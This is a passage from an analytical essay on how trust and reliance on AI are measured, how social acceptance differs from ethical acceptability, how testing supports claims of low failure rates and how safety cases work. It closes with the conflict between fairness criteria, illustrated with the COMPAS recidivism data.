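These definitions omit willingness because, on this view, a program has no real intent. They keep vulnerability, which means the person must see a bad outcome as both undesirable and possible. A loan officer who uses credit scores knows that a wrong score could end in a default. If she thought the scores could never be wrong, the question of trust would not arise. Distrust is also a belief, in this case that the system may not keep the contract. It too can be warranted, and then the user knows when to ignore the system's advice.

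If warranted trust is defined by its cause, a user's trust in an accurate system can still be unwarranted. A company may build a system with accurate predictions and a polished interface. If a user trusts it because of the interface, worse predictions would not reduce his trust, so his trust is unwarranted. To detect this, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, changing the model's real trustworthiness, perhaps by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust was warranted.

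Naming the contract also clarifies what it means to trust a model to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues argue that such trust concerns knowing when to expect a correct answer. Suppose a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay and is right half the time. An explanation then shows that it is right about 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. The lender can now follow the model's predictions for salaried applicants and reverse them for the self-employed, even though the model's accuracy is still 50 per cent.

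### Contracts with missing clauses

Jacovi and colleagues insist that the contract be explicit, but nobody can make all of it explicit when the problem is incompletely specified. They use the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI as examples of useful contracts. They match the requirements with documents and methods of analysis that could support them, but list neither for "fallback plan and general safety".

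A partial contract still supports trust in what it covers. If a doctor had trusted the pneumonia models to estimate risk under the usual hospital care because of their results on held-out patients, that trust would have been warranted. But a patient sent home was vulnerable to a different failure, which the contract did not cover. It is therefore dangerous to call a model trustworthy without saying what it can be trusted to do.

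The experiment that Jacovi and colleagues propose cannot find clauses missing from the contract, because researchers must identify a clause before they can change a model's ability to keep it. If they lower the model's accuracy and people's trust falls, they learn that trust responds to accuracy, but not whether it would respond to a fault that nobody has listed. Ordinary tests have the same limit. Jacovi and colleagues hold that a test is good evidence only if a system must be able to keep the contract to pass it. They say this standard is hard to meet for fairness, because each formal measure captures one aspect of what society asks for and no system can satisfy all of the measures.

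People normally give each other incomplete instructions. Baier might ask a neighbour to water the rubber tree once a week. If the pot cracks, Baier will expect the neighbour to find another, although she never mentioned pots. In *Trust*, a set of lectures, Baier describes a belief in other people's goodwill and competence that makes us willing to give them "discretionary powers in matters of concern to us". The neighbour's goodwill makes up for what the instructions left out. But the more discretion the neighbour has, the harder it is to say when she has gone too far.

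A machine has no goodwill, so trust in it must rest on something else. That might be the developer's goodwill, but Jacovi and colleagues count this as trust between people by proxy, and say that their definition of warranted trust does not apply to it.

Alternatively, the developer could add a general clause to the contract, such as "in cases nobody foresaw, do what the people affected would want". A language model can be trained to follow this clause, and may well do so most of the time. Testers can gather evidence of whether it does by using new cases from actual use. These will include common surprises but few rare ones, and someone still has to decide what the people affected would have wanted in each case.

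### Asking people whether they trust a system

The most direct way to measure trust is a questionnaire. In the Human-Computer Trust Scale, people rate nine statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover the system's competence, its benevolence, the risks of using it, and the legal or technical safeguards around it. The average rating is the trust score.

To learn how to interpret that score, Beltrão and colleagues pooled surveys in which 711 people watched a video about facial recognition by the police and 227 watched one about paying by facial recognition. Participants filled in the scale and also picked one of seven phrases, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers worked out which scores went with which phrases. Neighbouring phrases did not always have clearly different scores, so the researchers merged the seven phrases into four groups.

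They treat moderate-to-high trust as the desirable level and complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust. They assume this rather than derive it from how well either system performs. If a system deserved complete trust, their guideline would flag the people who had judged it correctly. They also warn that trust scores depend on context, which makes scores from different studies difficult to compare.

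Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many separate attitudes a questionnaire measures, by looking for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. For *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in China and the United States about generative AI. They used one sample of 1,546 people to find a structure and another of 1,426 to test it. They found four dimensions: emotional trust, trust in the system's competence, belief in its benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. They also distinguished six profiles of how people combined these dimensions.

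If trust has several dimensions, a single score can hide differences between them. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of statements about competence and benevolence, someone who gives 5 for competence and 1 for benevolence averages 3, the same as someone with no strong view of the system who gives 3 for everything. Researchers have not settled on the dimensions either. The Human-Computer Trust Scale includes safeguards but not emotional trust, while Sun and colleagues include emotional trust but have no separate dimension for safeguards. Factor analysis addresses only one part of construct validity, the structure of people's answers, and cannot show that people with high scores are right to trust the system.

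Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because they have nothing to lose. They examined seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for research on explaining language models. By their rough estimate, only two or three had tasks that were laborious enough for a person to depend on the model and that had a bad outcome if the model failed.

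People may not trust a system more after seeing it do useful work. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 157 people planned a semester's courses with a simulated human advisor. In some versions the advisor missed an invalid course choice, and in some of those an AI assistant helped catch the mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule. The advisor's mistakes lowered trust in the advisor, but seeing the AI correct them did not raise trust in the AI.

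The experiment had about 26 people in each of its six versions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers varied whether the AI had a mistake to catch but not how good it was at catching mistakes, so the result doesn't establish whether people's trust in the AI was warranted.

### Watching what people do

Researchers can also record what people do instead of relying on what they say. In most of these experiments, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Neither fraction shows whether reliance was appropriate, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

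*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and finds three views of what to count. Ten of the studies take the traditional view and compare the model's advice with the person's final answer. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. But this comparison doesn't separate people who recognised good advice from people who already had the same answer.

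Another 10 studies take the appropriateness view and therefore consider only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. In this view, relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. Two studies take the dominance view and assess whether the technology's influence made the final decision better or worse.

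| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
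| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The same behaviour can be labelled differently under different views of reliance, so a rate of over-reliance from one study may not be comparable with a rate from another. A person who starts out wrong and takes correct advice shows appropriate reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. If the person's first answer is wrong, the advice gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it, this counts as over-reliance under the traditional view even though the advice changed nothing, while the case is excluded under the appropriateness view.

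The evidence also comes from a narrow range of settings. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. About half of the studies listed recruiting lay people for tasks outside their expertise as a limitation.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80 of them. Anna always follows it. Ben follows 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. On the traditional view, a simple way to calculate the two kinds of error is:

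over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Ben follows the advice in 70 + 5 = 75 cases. In a yes-or-no case, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so he is correct in 70 + 15 = 85 cases.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100/100 = 100% | 75/100 = 75% |
| Over-reliance | 20/20 = 100% | 5/20 = 25% |
| Under-reliance | 0/80 = 0% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
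| Accuracy | 80/100 = 80% | 85/100 = 85% |

Anna agrees with the AI more often, but Ben makes better decisions. That would change if the AI were better. If it is right in a share a of cases, Anna's accuracy is a. If Ben goes on spotting right and wrong advice at the same rates, his accuracy is

0.875a + 0.75(1 − a)

Anna and Ben score the same when a is about 0.857. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, Anna scores 90 per cent and Ben about 86 per cent, although Anna still follows every piece of wrong advice. Someone who exercises no judgement can therefore score higher than someone who exercises quite a lot.

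The choice of denominator also matters. Raees and Papangelis give formulas that divide by the number of cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, so they require Ben's first answers. Suppose that where the AI was right, Ben was initially wrong in 30 cases and switched to the AI's answer in 20 of them. Where the AI was wrong, he was initially right in 18 cases and switched in 3 of them. In the other 2 cases where the AI was wrong, he had made the same mistake as the AI. He never changed an answer that matched the AI's.

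Ben's relative AI reliance is then 20/30, or 67 per cent, and his relative self-reliance is 15/18, or 83 per cent. Under the review's formulas, over-reliance includes only right answers that the person changed to wrong ones because of the advice. That happened in 3 of the 48 initial disagreements, or about 6 per cent. Under-reliance is 10/48, or about 21 per cent. For the same behaviour, Ben's over-reliance was twice his under-reliance by the simpler calculation, but his under-reliance is more than three times his over-reliance by the review's formulas.

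### When nobody knows the right answer

A researcher can calculate agreement from only the advice and the final answers. The switch fraction also requires the first answers. Over-reliance, under-reliance, accuracy, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance all require knowing which answers are right, and the labels in an incompletely specified task may not provide that information.

Suppose the 100 cases are patients, the AI recommends home or hospital, and it is right on 80 according to the recorded labels. Ben, a doctor, rejected ten of those 80 because they would have sent asthmatic patients home. If his objection was sound, the labels were wrong about those ten and the AI was right on only 70. Ben followed all 70 and rejected 25 of the 30 wrong recommendations. If the labels were instead wrong about ten of the other 70 patients, for whom he followed the advice, then he followed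 60 of the 70 right recommendations and rejected only 15 of the 30 wrong ones.

| What counts as right | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded labels | 75% | 25% | 12.5% | 85% |
| Labels wrong on ten patients where Ben rejected the advice | 75% | 17% | 0% | 95% |
| Labels wrong on ten patients where Ben followed the advice | 75% | 50% | 14% | 75% |

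Ben makes the same decisions in every row, but he looks like an excellent judge of the AI's advice in one row and appears to do worse than Anna's original 80 per cent in another. We could not tell which row is correct by adding more patients with the same kind of label.

Researchers can look for a better standard than the labels, such as the judgment of an expert panel or later outcomes. But experts may overlook the same thing as whoever chose the labels, and outcomes are often missing for the option nobody took. For example, a lender who turns an applicant down never learns whether that person would have repaid. Narrowing the question can help, because a study that measures reliance only on advice with a checkable answer will produce sound figures for that advice.

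Raees and Papangelis note that metrics for appropriate reliance come mainly from classification tasks, where the answer is fixed and the person accepts or rejects it, while the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer. Zhang and colleagues' judge models, for instance, gave conflicting verdicts on whether the science curriculum without evolution complied with OpenAI's rules. If the parent used the curriculum, a researcher would record appropriate reliance if they accepted the verdict that it complied, and over-reliance if they accepted the verdict that it didn't.

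## Acceptance and acceptability

A town that lets driverless cars onto its streets has accepted them, whether or not it should have. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) defines social acceptance as the fact that a community accepts or merely tolerates a new technology. Surveys and adoption figures can record this. Acceptability is the moral question of whether people ought to accept the technology, given its risks, its benefits and how both are distributed.

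Acceptance and acceptability are easy to confuse because surveys often ask people how acceptable they find a technology. De Groot, Schweiger and Schubert (2020), in *Social Influence, Risk and Benefit Perceptions*, surveyed a representative sample of 948 people in the United Kingdom about nuclear power and shale gas. The benefits people saw in each technology were key to explaining how acceptable they judged it. But such surveys measure people's opinions about acceptability, and those opinions may be mistaken. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, a survey experiment on generative AI, found that among people shown concerns about privacy, fairness and bias, those who saw a greater risk of ethical conflict accepted the technology less. This suggests that ethical worries affect acceptance, but it doesn't show whether those worries are justified.

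### One without the other

Taebi cites a case of acceptance without acceptability from research by Wigley and Shrader-Frechette. A company asked communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. The facility was a uranium enrichment plant, a type of chemical plant that carries radiological risks. The company never told the communities exactly what the facility was or gave them a quantitative risk estimate. It also consulted communities farther away while ignoring the people who lived closest to the proposed sites.

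Wind parks come closest to the opposite case. Taebi cites examples of local communities that opposed wind parks while the wider public endorsed the technology. A particular park may be acceptable even though its neighbours reject it, if it is safe and the developer has consulted them and compensated them fairly. But opposition can also be a sign that something is wrong. The neighbours may be objecting because they live with the turbines while a whole region gets the electricity.

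Even fully informed and willing consent would not guarantee acceptability. Several European countries have considered sharing an underground store for nuclear waste. A shared store could use the best available rock and reduce the number of dangerous sites, which would benefit future generations. But a poor country might agree to host it because it needed the money, and Taebi argues that such consent could reflect an imbalance of power. Surveys also cannot include the future generations who would be exposed to the waste.

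Taebi wants the people exposed to a risk to be involved in the decision, as well as ethicists. They have a right to know about the risk and a claim to be heard, and they often have local knowledge that experts lack. He proposes using the philosopher John Rawls's method of wide reflective equilibrium. Participants compare their considered judgements about particular cases with general principles and moral theories, and revise all three until they fit together. Taebi admits that the process may not end in agreement and that its use for this purpose still needs testing. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, a study of three projects that reused water for drinking, concludes that even an ideal participation strategy cannot ensure ethical acceptability.

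*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) identifies two problems with accepting a new technology's risks only if everyone exposed to them gives informed consent. Each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. And if people have little experience of operating the technology, some of its risks are unknown, so the information needed for informed consent may not exist. Van de Poel therefore treats the introduction of such a technology as an experiment on society. He wants it introduced gradually, with people watching for unexpected effects, and judges its introduction by four principles from medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies his framework to AI at work. Employers can use the principles to decide what to consider, but not to calculate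 how acceptable a system is.

### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find such a number in accident statistics. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit. If so, the risks people already ran would reveal the risks they found acceptable, a method known as revealed preference. Starr estimated the chance of death and the benefit in money for several activities, and suggested that

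R ∝ B³

where R is the acceptable risk and B the benefit. Doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable. He also suggested that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's own data and got different exponents from his. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities, it rose with roughly the sixth power, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 64. The involuntary curve was fitted to three points, because Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves also crossed, which made any fixed ratio between them speculative.

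Some of Starr's data points could also change greatly under different assumptions. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry instead and got at most about $100. Part of Starr's evidence for a cubic relationship was that miners' wages rose with their accident rates, but he had counted the whole wage as payment for risk. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as ordinary pay for the work, the relationship became roughly a straight line. They did not claim that their own curves were right, since there were too few points to support any curve. Starr had attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen were partly criticising readers who treated those results as laws of behaviour.

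Better data would have corrected the curve, but the inference from it would still have been flawed. The accident records show what people did with the information and money they had at the time. For instance, Americans drove more as cars became safer, but they were also becoming richer, so greater car use does not prove that they judged the remaining danger acceptable.

Regulators still use a form of revealed preference. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* explains how American agencies arrived at $6.1 million as the value of preventing a death. Labour market studies found that workers who faced an extra 1 in 100,000 annual risk of a fatal accident earned about $61 a year more. Among 100,000 such workers, that risk adds one expected death a year, and their extra pay totals $6.1 million. This gives regulators a consistent way to compare safety rules, but any flaw in the original wage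 bargain also distorts the figure. Workers who didn't know about the danger, or had no other job to go to, lower the value used for everybody.

### Asking people how much risk they would accept

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they asked people directly. In a study published in 1978, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much risk would be acceptable for each.

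The participants saw little systematic relationship between the current risks and benefits of the 30 items, and they thought most of the risks were too high. This is a problem for Starr's argument, because it means people were living with risks they did not find acceptable. Once the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels participants called acceptable, more beneficial activities had higher risks. Starr was therefore partly right about what people want, although existing risks were a poor guide to it.

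His single measure of risk, the chance of death, did less well. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein review this study and later ones in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Experts' judgements of risk closely tracked estimates of annual deaths. Lay people could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of risk also reflected other things, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. They could therefore disagree with experts about how risky a hazard was even when they agreed on how many people it killed.

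Many of these characteristics are correlated. For example, people who call a hazard voluntary also tend to call it controllable and well understood. Factor analysis reduced the ratings to two main dimensions: how much dread a hazard evokes and how well people think it is understood. The more dread a hazard evoked, the more people wanted the risk reduced and strictly regulated. Dread predicted these preferences better than perceived understanding did.

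One could try to keep a single number by giving large accidents more weight. A common proposal sets the social cost of an accident that kills N people at

cost ∝ N^α

with α greater than 1, so that one accident with 100 deaths counts for more than 100 accidents with one death each. Slovic and colleagues reply with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. It caused no immediate deaths, and they expected few or no later ones from cancer, so the formula gives it a cost close to zero for any α. Yet it damaged the whole American nuclear industry. They suggest that the public took the accident as information about what might happen at other reactors.

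Otway and a colleague argued in 1982 that the surveys missed the real public dispute over risk, which was about whether the institutions making the decisions were legitimate and whether hazards and benefits were fairly shared. Slovic and colleagues answered that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy without resolving everything. Their results support the more modest claim that a regulator who counts only expected deaths will leave out things people care about, but they can't show how much weight those things deserve. Dread of a hazard, for example, may reflect a real potential for catastrophe, or it may come from a frightening association, such as the one between nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

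### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose a community avoids these questions by agreeing on a maximum failure rate. It then has to find out whether a system meets it. If a system fails with probability r on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − r)ⁿ

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 0.05:

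n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r. A claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The 95 per cent describes the test, in that if the true rate were r or higher, a run of that length without a failure would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7/r.

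Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial gives

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

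A car safer than a human driver could easily fail this test. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would average three deaths in 275 million miles. One twice as safe would average 1.5, and its chance of passing by having none is e⁻¹·⁵, or about 22 per cent. A car ten times as safe would pass about 74 per cent of the time. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a car is more dangerous than a human driver.

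A larger fleet of 2,500 cars, driving at the same speed, would finish in six months. But if those cars drive on public roads, other road users bear the risk before anyone knows how large it is. This is the kind of experiment van de Poel has in mind.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula counts only the failures that testers have decided to record. If they count only deaths in crashes, a car that stops in front of an ambulance and delays a patient has no recorded failures. Driving more miles would not change this, because the formula has no term for failures missing from the testers' list. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the same gap in their safety scenario.

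The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. If only 1 per cent of the 275 million test miles were driven in snow, that would be 2.75 million miles. With no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate in snow would be about 1.09 per million miles, 100 times higher than the limit for all conditions together, so a city with long winters could not rely on the overall figure. Developers also update the software during testing. If they add together miles driven by different versions, they are assuming that no update made the car more dangerous, but if they restart the count after each update, they may never reach 275 million.

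The last assumption is that people agree on the threshold. Kalra and Paddock compare driverless cars with the average human driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. If people wanted driverless cars to be ten times safer, the fleet of 100 would have to drive 2.75 billion miles, which would take 125 years. People might also want separate limits for passengers, who chose the car, and pedestrians, who did not. A car that halved passenger deaths but increased pedestrian deaths could meet the overall limit and still be unacceptable.

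Familiar risk thresholds may not come from a judgement about acceptability. An article on Econlib traces the common one-in-a-million standard to the US Food and Drug Administration's search for a number essentially equal to zero. According to the article, one in a million is also roughly a person's chance of dying in any given hour. Such a threshold is useful for identifying negligible risks, but it can't be used to determine whether a larger risk is worth taking for its benefit.

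### How institutions decide without a measure

Regulators often require somebody to make a judgement and record the reasons. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring and hiring. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them. The provider must be able to judge that the residual risk, which remains after these measures, is acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

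The Act gives no general figure for acceptable residual risk, and a single number would hardly work for both a credit model and a medical device. It requires providers to test a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance and that suit its purpose. This prevents a provider from choosing a lenient threshold after seeing the results, but still leaves much of the choice to the provider. The people exposed to the risk do not decide whether it is acceptable, and a provider cannot assess a hazard that nobody could reasonably foresee.

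These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways have a more developed way to set out this kind of judgement, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a driverless shuttle, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on one university campus at up to 15 miles an hour. The developer divides this into smaller claims, for instance that the shuttle detects pedestrians and that it stops if a sensor fails. Each needs its own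 evidence, such as test results, an analysis of the brakes or a formal guarantee about part of the software. The developer must also argue that the smaller claims together establish the main one.

An incomplete specification does the most damage at that last step. A reviewer can check the evidence that the shuttle detects pedestrians but cannot confirm that the list of hazards is complete. If the argument is written down, though, the reviewer can challenge it. She can ask what happens when a wheelchair user crosses at night, and the developer must either point to the evidence or change the claim. She can also object to the word "acceptably", because a safety case needs a standard of acceptable risk, and that standard cannot be derived from test results.

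A written case can also produce false confidence. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. People who set out to show that a system is safe have a reason to stop looking for dangers once the argument seems complete. An independent reviewer with the time to examine the case and the authority to reject it reduces this problem.

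AI developers have begun to use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI published a post on safety cases for frontier training, the training of the most capable models. The model changes during training, so evidence from the start of a run may not hold a month later. The safety case therefore needs to include limits on what the model can access in the meantime and a rule for when to stop.

An organisation may simply record as accepted whatever it cannot resolve. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) observes that software security has traditionally treated the part of a system's behaviour that nobody understands as "accepted risk". The phrase refers to acceptance by the organisation, even if its customers would suffer the harm.

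Developers also describe the remaining risk in words. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, give some dangers ratings such as "very low" instead of probabilities. Other judgements compare a model with a threshold. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true because a model can help such people considerably and still fall short of a particular threshold. To judge whether the risk is acceptable, a reader has to examine both where Anthropic set the threshold and the evidence that the model is below it.

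A developer without a complete list of possible failures has good reason to describe risk in words, because it has no sound way to calculate an overall probability. A figure such as 0.02 per cent would suggest knowledge that the developer doesn't have. But a phrase like "very low" can hide large disagreements. One reader may take it to mean a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in 100,000. For an accident that would kill a million people, the first implies 1,000 expected deaths a year and the second 10.

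Experience is unlikely to show which reader is right. By the same formula as for the cars, ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 accident-free years under unchanged conditions. If the developer says which observations would make it raise a verbal rating, outsiders can look for those observations and check the rating sooner.

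## Fairness and its competing definitions

A driverless car that protects its passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk may be unfair even if it reduces total deaths. Researchers have written many formulas for fairness, and Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that this work advanced without interpretability. Fairness is therefore a good test of whether a formal definition can supply what an incompletely specified problem leaves out.

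### What the formulas require

Suppose a court uses a model to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The model gives each defendant a score S, and the court treats anyone who scores above a threshold t as high risk. Let Y be 1 if the defendant reoffends and 0 otherwise, and let G be the defendant's group, a or b. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines four criteria that researchers have proposed for such a model.

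- **Calibration.** Among people with the same score, the same share of each group reoffends. For every score s, P(Y=1 | S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 | S=s, G=b).
- **Equal positive predictive value**, or predictive parity. Among people rated high risk, the same share of each group reoffends: P(Y=1 | S>t, G=a) = P(Y=1 | S>t, G=b).
- **Equal error rates.** The groups have the same false positive rate, P(S>t | Y=0), and the same false negative rate, P(S≤t | Y=1).
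- **Statistical parity.** The model rates the same share of each group as high risk: P(S>t | G=a) = P(S>t | G=b).

A stricter version of calibration also requires the scores to be accurate probabilities, so that in each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.

Positive predictive value and the false positive rate are easy to mix up. To calculate positive predictive value, an auditor starts with the people the model flagged and finds what share reoffended. To calculate the false positive rate, she starts with the people who did not reoffend and finds what share the model flagged.

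### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire that asks about past arrests, employment and housing, among other things, but not race. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results and counts scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

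| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

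ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica answered that this was the point of view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal would see it very differently.

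Chouldechova's analysis settled some of the objections. Critics had called ProPublica's cutoff too low, but she found a large gap in error rates at a higher cutoff too. Adjusting for age, sex, past offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants before the adjustment and 1.72 times as high after it. She also confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had roughly equal positive predictive values for the two groups at the disputed cutoffs.

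ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the mistake inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The positive predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high. The false positive and false negative rates changed little, so the mistake does not undermine ProPublica's main finding.

### Why the criteria conflict

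Both sides had described the same table correctly. Chouldechova showed that no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides, because the two groups had different base rates. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who reoffend.

Take a group of N people, of whom pN reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the model misses, so it correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. For each person the model flags correctly, it therefore flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

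FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, but one has a base rate of 0.5 and the other 0.3. In the first group, 500 of every 1,000 people reoffend and the model flags 350 of them. Since these are 70 per cent of everyone it flags, it also flags 150 people who do not reoffend, and the FPR is 150/500 = 0.30. In the second group, it flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend and 90 of the 700 who do not, so the FPR is 90/700, or about 0.13. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second, although a high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both.

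In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If white defendants had kept their base rate but had the same PPV and FNR as black defendants, then by the identity their false positive rate would have been about 27 per cent. The rate for black defendants was 45 per cent, so the gap would have been somewhat smaller than the one ProPublica found, but still large.

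A developer can choose which quantity to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculates that, to give black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants while keeping the PPV equal, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 per cent of the black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28 per cent in ProPublica's data. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

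Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They require the strict version of calibration within each group. They also require people who do not reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who do. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so in each group

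(1 − p)x + py = p

or, unless y is 1,

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which means the base rates are equal. The exception is when y = 1, because x must then be 0 and the scores predict everyone's behaviour perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human judge's estimates.

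How much an unequal error rate matters depends on what the court does with the rating. If a high-risk rating added six months in jail, then at the false positive rates ProPublica reported, black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 6 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 1.3 months, longer in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend. If the rating instead gave people access to useful services, the same false positives would benefit black defendants. The table is the same in both cases, so a formula applied to it alone can't distinguish them.

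### The outcome inside the formulas

Every criterion on Chouldechova's list except statistical parity contains the outcome Y, so an auditor needs a record of Y, which may be a poor proxy for what people care about. Courts want to know about new crimes, but ProPublica could count only new arrests. According to federal figures that Chouldechova cites, American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so many people who reoffended may be recorded as people who didn't.

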